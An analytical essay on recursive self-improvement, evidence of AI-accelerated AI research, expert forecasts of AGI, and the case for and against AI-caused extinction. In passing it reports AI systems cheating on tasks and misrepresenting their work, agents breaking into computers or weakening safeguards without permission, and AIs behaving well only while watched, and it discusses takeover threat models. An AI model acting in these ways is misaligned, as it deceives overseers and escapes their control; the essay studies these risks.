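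Experiments also take time. Luuk models researchers who differ only in how well they choose which idea to test. Suppose one idea in ten is good. A researcher who spots a good idea nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks at random, tests a good one 91 per cent of the time. A researcher who spots one only one time in ten tests a good one 19 per cent of the time. The first is less than five times as fast as the second, and could never be more than nine times as fast, however rare good ideas were. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who chose perfectly took about 95 times as long when each test took a hundred times as long.

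The cap on the advantage depends on the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of test. A better researcher might also find a test that takes a tenth of the time. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. It matters more for what an AI might do afterwards in biology or engineering.

### Knowing what counts as better

An AI that rewrites its own training code a thousand times needs a way to choose which version to keep. If the score it uses to compare versions is slightly wrong, repeated rewriting will raise the score rather than improve the AI. Genewein and colleagues' Evaluation Problem is most serious when an AI repeatedly improves itself, because an error in one generation can carry over into the next.

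The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A critic, Cindy Wu, had told him that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel replied that AI research has plenty of good measures. Developers can test how well a model predicts unseen text, how many open mathematical problems it solves, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether it discovers general relativity when trained only on texts from before 1700. Methods that improve one of these scores often help with other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind language models, to translate text, but it also works well for generating images.

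Patel is right that a developer doesn't need a perfect definition of intelligence, any more than an athlete needs a perfect definition of fitness. A varied set of tests is also harder to game than one test. But his examples are mostly tasks of the kind AI already does best. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard programming test. Newer agents are probably better, but the result shows that work can pass a test and still fall well short of what people wanted. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. An automated laboratory would have to catch this reliably, with fewer people checking.

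Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can produce these without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do machine-learning research presumably could too. In later stages of training, the supply of good data still depends on whether someone can check the answers.

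### What METR found at Anthropic

By 2026, people debating the loop had some evidence from inside an AI company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per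 cent of the current acceleration.

The main weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word on the most important question, how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were included. The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

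The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers the plausible alternative explanation that Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models that it had trained heavily by reward. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up in 2024, with the best scores on its index growing 90 per cent faster from April, roughly when reasoning models emerged. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It credits AI with most of the speed of progress since then, but could not publish its reasons.

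Tadepalli suggests that another cause is more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training the final model. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also give them more of this computing power. By the formula above, quadrupling research labour alone would make software progress 2.1 times as fast. If computing power for experiments also doubled, labour would need to rise only 2.3-fold to reach the same speed. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. However, he infers the extra computing power largely from Anthropic's incentives, so his argument is a reason to doubt the 80 per cent but doesn't provide a measurement to replace it.

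If METR is right, the researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that software normally provides 60 per cent of progress and additional computing power the other 40. To double the total while computing power grows as before, software has to contribute 160 instead of 60, or 2.7 times as much. If researchers' labour and experiments matter equally to software, labour has to rise by the square of that, about sevenfold. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

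That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Newer models seem to speed programmers up. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the increase still implies individual researchers were more than twice as productive.

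METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

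### Prediction loss and task length

A second measurement uses the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

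With so few models, a handful of good ones can bend the trend sharply. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the analysis, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, released the results of about two years of research at once in March 2026, and then caught up on computing power as well. If this explanation is right, AI need not have contributed to the improvement, and loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of later training, as Jared Kaplan objected when OpenAI proposed it as a yardstick.

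The third measurement is the length of task that AI can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent success rate. In early 2025, models almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on those that take people more than about four hours.

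METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR updated its tasks, the early-2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that recent growth was about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

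This method stops working when models get too good for the test. Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which made it hard to tell how long a task it could manage and whether the apparent acceleration was real. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much of people's work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, another test of this kind, where models get only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

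Loss and time horizons measure how fast AI is improving, but not why. Progress on both could speed up because companies spent more or had a good idea, even if AI did none of the research. Only METR's work at Anthropic addresses the cause directly.

### Tasks and progress

In a short note in September 2026, Narayanan summed up one sceptical reading, that automating tasks is not the same as automating progress. By Anthropic's figures, its engineers merge eight times as much code, but its models improve about twice as fast. The gap is presumably due partly to code that nobody needed and partly to time spent waiting for experiments or for someone to decide what to try next. As AI makes the easy tasks nearly effortless, progress depends increasingly on the remaining tasks.

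The technologist Ramez Naam expressed this doubt by asking, *Where's the intelligence explosion?* He had argued in 2014 that designing a mind might get disproportionately harder as the mind got more intelligent, so that a self-improving AI would slow down, as in the β = 1.25 column. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who thought an explosion would begin as soon as AI could program. By May 2026 AI was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code, yet AI companies still ran much like other companies, with staff and product launches. Chan and colleagues answer that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which the loop would sustain itself, but are probably getting close. The growth model supports them to some extent, because R becomes proportional to S only when AI does nearly all the research, and until then both sides should expect a modest speed-up.

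Patel made the opposite case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He accepts that AI has been better at solving well-defined mathematical problems than at asking deep new questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things, but AI companies mostly want to know what works. Recent progress in AI has needed little new theory, and much of it came from persistently combining existing ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from parts that already existed. Finding such combinations is close to what AI now does in mathematics.

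This is the strongest part of Patel's argument, and it partly answers Narayanan. If AI progress consists largely of many well-defined improvements, automating the work of making them automates much of the progress. It is less clear that the largest advances come this way. Recognising in 2015 that the transformer was worth building would have taken judgement about which of many possible combinations to try at scale. Today, a wrong guess can occupy a large part of a company's computers for months. AI may be acquiring that judgement. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes predicts better than experts which research ideas will work, but they mention that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

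The next year or so should help show which reading is right. If AI's improvements to AI are compounding, Anthropic's rate of improvement should keep rising, to three or four times the old rate and beyond, without a matching rise in computing power. If nostalgebraist is right about a one-time gain, the rate should stay at about twice the old one or fall back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

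Even a rising rate would leave the last step of Patel's argument untested. He grants that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. His example is that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to close such gaps, because each new generation of models has been better than the last at nearly everything. That has been true so far, but people chose what those generations learned to do. An automated laboratory that improves whatever it can score might make models far better at mathematics well before it makes them competent at editing video.

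## How likely forecasters think it is

The next year or two should show how far automated research can advance AI. Until then, any probability has to come from forecasters, whose dates for very advanced AI range from next year to the second half of the century. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but a surprising amount comes from people answering different questions.

### What the largest panel expects

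The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys more than 300 AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff at policy think tanks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round of questions about AGI held in April and May 2026.

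LEAP defines "AGI" as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is far more demanding than matching a typical person, and in some ways it is closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI.

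The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but the date only applies if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so an even chance comes in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

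The word "every" also makes the date later. Suppose there are 500 such occupations and that, in some year, AI has a 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard in each. If the chances were independent, the chance of meeting the standard in all 500 would be 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. The chances are in fact closely linked, so the figure would be much higher, but a single occupation in which AI fell short could still delay "AGI" for years after AI had changed most office work. A footnote in the institute's summary defines the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher human standard but allows more exceptions.

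In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that a "rapid progress" scenario best described the world in 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute reported this as the probability of the scenario, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it. But an expected share of the panel is not a probability, just as expecting a candidate to get 23 per cent of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 23 per cent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report after online commenters explained the mistake.

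Two other large recent surveys did not produce dates. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76 per cent of 475 researchers told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025 that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Someone could hold that view and still expect another method to work soon. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51 per cent of them agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24 per cent disagreed. They answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived.

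### How the answers moved

Older surveys are useful mainly for comparison. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts, a research group, later used the same phrase for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is harder to achieve. It also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

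| Survey | Target | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Professionals' non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |

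The two AI Impacts surveys were only fourteen months apart, with ChatGPT released in between, and the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. But in the 2023 survey, the date was 69 years later when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. This inconsistency suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view and were responding to whatever each question brought to mind.

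The forecast also depends on which average is used. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median year of 2040 for a 50 per cent chance of their milestone, but a mean of 2081, because a few people chose years many centuries away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts has to make similar choices. Its respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves.

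Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence directly, which is unusual. They asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years, of high-level machine intelligence existing. The median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty. For thirty years, people who had attended conferences on AGI gave 90 per cent, while a group drawn from the most-cited AI researchers gave 50 per cent. The conference attendees were more than twice as likely to reply, which raised the overall figure.

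Any voluntary survey may overrepresent believers in superintelligent AI if sceptics are more likely to decline it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 people invited to an AI Impacts survey and declined because he disliked how it framed the questions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and concludes that every group had moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

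### Individual forecasts in late 2026

The forecasters with the earliest dates mostly work at AI companies or follow them closely. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. He means, roughly, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, but his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including whatever let Einstein find general relativity. His forecast may therefore be the bolder of the two, even though his date is later.

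Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a much lower threshold than DeepMind's. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) also reports that some experts think superintelligence may be only a year away.

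The forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, show how easily dates for different milestones get mixed up. In October 2026 Voss reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back from 2027 to 2034, a revision he had made in January. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave his new median for an "automated coder", which he had brought forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Someone who saw only the October headline would think he had become more sceptical, although his latest revision was to an earlier date.

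Other well-informed people expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded a company to automate work, which gives them a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but they said on Patel's podcast in April 2025 that they expected AGI in about 2045 or later. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They give no date for superintelligence because they doubt the concept. All four made these forecasts before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 and may have since changed them.

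Sceptics about today's methods don't always give late dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 post in which Yann LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route, but his date is much earlier than the median LEAP expert's.

### One forecaster and three definitions

Suppose someone asks a forecaster named Nadia for the chance of "superhuman AI" by the end of 2030. She gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will match a typical person at most cognitive tasks by then. If that happens, she gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will also match the best experts in every field by then, because it may stay weak where nobody can check its answers. If it does match them, she gives a 25 per cent chance that it will also beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts, as DeepMind's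 threshold requires.

| Definition | Calculation | Nadia's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person at most tasks | 0.8 | 80% |
| Best experts in every field | 0.8 × 0.4 | 32% |
| DeepMind's threshold | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 8% |

Nadia's beliefs about the future are the same in every row, but one journalist could truthfully report that she considers superhuman AI very likely and another that she considers it unlikely. If an interviewer asked her about "superintelligence" without defining it, and she thought the second and third definitions were equally likely to be the intended one, she might say 20 per cent, which is not her probability under either definition.

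News can easily change an estimate less than a different definition would. If an AI proof impressed Nadia enough that she raised the 40 per cent to 60, her second estimate would rise from 32 to 48 per cent. That is a big rise, but much smaller than the gap between the first row and the second. Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. If Nadia gives 32 per cent for the best-experts definition and a colleague gives 32 per cent for DeepMind's, they seem to agree, although the colleague expects far more from AI.

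Some published forecasts give no definition at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how one of them will be graded. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions each autumn, which few forecasters do, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition, his grade for this one would depend mostly on how he defines AGI once the year is over.

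### Who has been right so far

AI has a long history of failed predictions. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an earlier example. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had noticed that coal production kept doubling, argued that human thought was accelerating in the same way and that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

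These predictions came from enthusiasts, and the field as a whole was often more cautious. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when AI would reach the level of an adult human. The most common answer was more than fifty years. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41 per cent of those voting said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years.

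Recent enthusiasts have mostly been wrong too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had come due by September, and four of those had failed, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which seldom come from careful forecasters.

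Cautious forecasters were wrong about the same medal. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since about two in every hundred events with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen, but more misses followed, nearly all in the same direction.

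Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

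LEAP's panellists did better on that question, though they were deeply divided. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports 81 per cent for the most optimistic quarter and 30 per cent for the least optimistic. In the panel's spring 2026 round, all three groups expected that, by the end of 2026, the best model would be able to complete software tasks of between three and four hours 80 per cent of the time. Part of that forecast came true before the survey closed. METR reported on 8 May, with three days left, that a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

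Todd also underestimated how fast AI would progress. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. He gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thinks only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly, because what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

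Todd's correction may not apply to the current forecasts, because it comes from predictions about the next few months and errors could grow much faster over longer periods. Simon's forecast that machines would do all human work was too optimistic by more than a factor of three. If the correction did apply, Hassabis's two to three years would become anything from two to nine, which still puts AGI no later than about 2035.

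Kokotajlo probably has the most impressive record on the believers' side. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which imagined unusually rapid progress. Both are good reasons to take Kokotajlo seriously, but many people write scenarios, and we remember the ones that come true. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will also look good in a period of fast progress, whether or not they understand its causes.

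This record is a good reason to expect AI's measured abilities to arrive sooner than LEAP's experts said in spring 2026, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which would have to be better than people at everything. The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems are all mathematics, so the forecasters who missed all three may have made one large mistake rather than three separate ones. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve where a computer can check the answer. Nobody has a track record yet in forecasting whether AI will improve as quickly at running a hospital. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

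### Williams's low prior

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic acknowledges AI's progress and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Williams's doubts are about how soon superintelligence will come and how much difference it will make.

Williams's first reason concerns priors, the probabilities a person should start from before looking at the particular evidence. Extraordinary things seldom happen, so an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The people he is answering predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, so they should need very strong evidence.

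As a rough illustration, suppose only farming and industry count as comparable transformations in the last 10,000 years. That is two in 2,000 five-year periods, which suggests a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that another will begin in the next five years. Suppose also that what AI has done by 2026 is 50 times as likely if a transformation is imminent as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability to about 5 per cent. If the evidence were 500 times as likely, the probability would be about a third.

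The prior depends heavily on when the count starts. Starting in 1700 gives one transformation in 65 periods, and the same 50-fold evidence then raises the probability to about 44 per cent. It is somewhat unfair to start the count shortly before the event being counted, but the Stone Age is also a poor guide to a world with billions of educated people and computers. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future often depend on assumptions like this one about the right time frame, and that technical knowledge of AI can't settle them.

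Superforecasters usually pay close attention to how often similar things have happened before, yet those on the LEAP panel don't seem to think an enormous change is very unlikely. The panel used a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Superforecasters gave AI a 23 per cent chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 8.5 per cent chance of reaching level 10. Experts gave 24 and 11 per cent. Both groups therefore put the chance of a change at least as large as agriculture at about one in three. They think level 8 is the most likely outcome, however, and 2040 is much further off than the few years in Williams's target.

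Williams's prior also counts more strongly against some of the predictions than others. Society has rarely changed suddenly, which is direct evidence against a sudden transformation soon. History is weaker evidence against superintelligence itself, because many machines have quickly overtaken people at particular tasks, and no earlier attempt to build general intelligence had this much computing power. A superintelligence that took thirty years to change the economy would break fewer historical patterns than one that changed it in three.

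### Speed, scale and direction

Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the believers may be right. He concedes even more about the direction of AI progress, because he thinks the best arguments count only against its speed and scale.

This is mostly right about speed. Slow experiments, scarce computers and ideas that get harder to find are reasons to expect slower progress. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but about thirty years later than Simon and Newell predicted.

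Scale is harder to separate from direction. If someone predicted that a twelve-year-old growing six centimetres a year would reach three metres, nobody would call the prediction directionally correct. If AI kept improving but levelled off at about the standard of a good professional in law, management and medicine, Williams could say that the believers had been right about the direction, even though there would be no superintelligence. His concession therefore supports the claim that AI will become much more capable than it is now, but it doesn't by itself support the claim that AI will far exceed people at virtually everything.

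Some sceptics do dispute the direction. One group thinks current systems can only recombine human concepts, and so aren't getting better at what a superintelligence would need. AI's proofs of open problems have made this harder to believe than it was a year ago, but haven't refuted it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing but deny that control over the world must come with them. Williams could reply that these aren't the strongest sceptical arguments, though Narayanan and Kapoor's seems to me at least as strong as the appeal to low priors.

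Where his concession holds, sceptics have less reason for comfort than they might expect. Erdil and Besiroglu's date is 2045, and LEAP's experts give about a 40 per cent chance that AI will outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk job by 2050. A person who is thirty today would then be in their early fifties, with perhaps fifteen years of work left.

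## Whether extinction or utopia would have to follow

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with something like today's methods and understanding. They do not claim this about every possible superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction from a superintelligence built this way above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

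The argument has three main premises:

1. Training an AI does not reliably give it the aims its developers intended.
2. Most of the aims it might have instead leave no room for people.
3. If a system far abler than people has aims that conflict with theirs, the system gets its way.

An "aim" here does not require feelings. The chess program Stockfish aims to win in the sense that it finds another way to win whenever its opponent blocks one.

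### Aims that nobody intended

Nobody can tell from a trained network's weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who had surviving children. A taste for sweet food helped those ancestors, and people still have it, but people now also make sucralose, which tastes sweet and has no calories.

*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI on a video game where a coin always lay at the end of the level. The AI appeared to learn to fetch the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected the coin. Fetching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so the training could not favour the intended aim.

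However, evolution had no supervisor, whereas engineers can pause training, try clever tests and change what they don't like, as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, since people who kept choosing the gentler puppies mostly got gentle dogs. But a dog doesn't know that it is being assessed. MIRI worries that a capable AI would know, and that its good behaviour while it couldn't take over would reveal little about what it would do if it could. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into computers or weakened safeguards without permission. This is good evidence that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour, but not that these systems wanted a world without people.

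The best objection is that people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines developers who start with an AI they can trust on research tasks that would take an expert a year. They ask it to build a successor that they can trust on two-year tasks, and so on. Each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust. The essay answers that the first AI only has to follow instructions on tasks much like those it was trained on.

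One commenter on the essay doubts even that, because Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. A computer can catch some of that cheating, but nobody can automatically check whether a change has made an AI more trustworthy. Small risks of failure also add up over generations of AI. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on its good behaviour, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only 60 per cent. That figure would be higher if later generations caught earlier mistakes, and lower if AI improved so fast that there were few generations to learn from. The essay concludes that the arguments fit a probability of AI takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, which seems about right and is far from near-certainty.

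### Room for people

Nearly any large project goes better with more energy, more materials and fewer rivals. MIRI infers that a superintelligence with unintended aims would use up what people need to live, or get rid of people because they might build a competitor, even if it disliked no one. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats the book's comparison with orangutans, whose forests some people clear even though most people wish the animals well.

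But orangutans still exist, partly because keeping some of them alive takes few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the same point about humans. Sparing them would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually control. (A billionth of the world's yearly economic output is a little over $100,000.) An AI that cared about people even slightly might be willing to accept that.

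The notes give an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least this small motive, and a 20 per cent chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, perhaps because several AIs were racing one another. The chance that the AI has the motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 68 per cent. People could also die in other ways, such as in a pandemic that an AI releases to win power. The notes' final estimate is a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction if misaligned AIs take over, with about half of all people dying on average.

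A reader who accepted this reasoning still gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would care even a little, because training good enough to make it care about people would probably have prevented the takeover. Redwood Research also concedes that human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities. Nobody has the evidence to settle these numbers. Survival could also mean living in a shelter on a planet whose oceans have boiled. Sparing people would take little from the AI, which is a good reason to doubt that everyone would die, but it should not much reassure anyone worried about losing control.

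### Winning against everyone

The book compares a war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, and so do almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. Greater capability doesn't automatically bring power, however, and the scientists would still have to wait for their experiments. MIRI accepts that but expects such fast thinkers to need few tests, much as engineers rely on careful planning when they can launch a space probe only once.

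In a 2023 essay for Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations. A superintelligence would presumably know this and want to keep people alive, at least until machines could do all that work. That would take a long time, and people could intervene along the way.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has long studied nuclear strategy, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would also be difficult. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the RAND researchers thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction and considered pandemics the bigger threat. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control wouldn't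 need to kill everyone quickly, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

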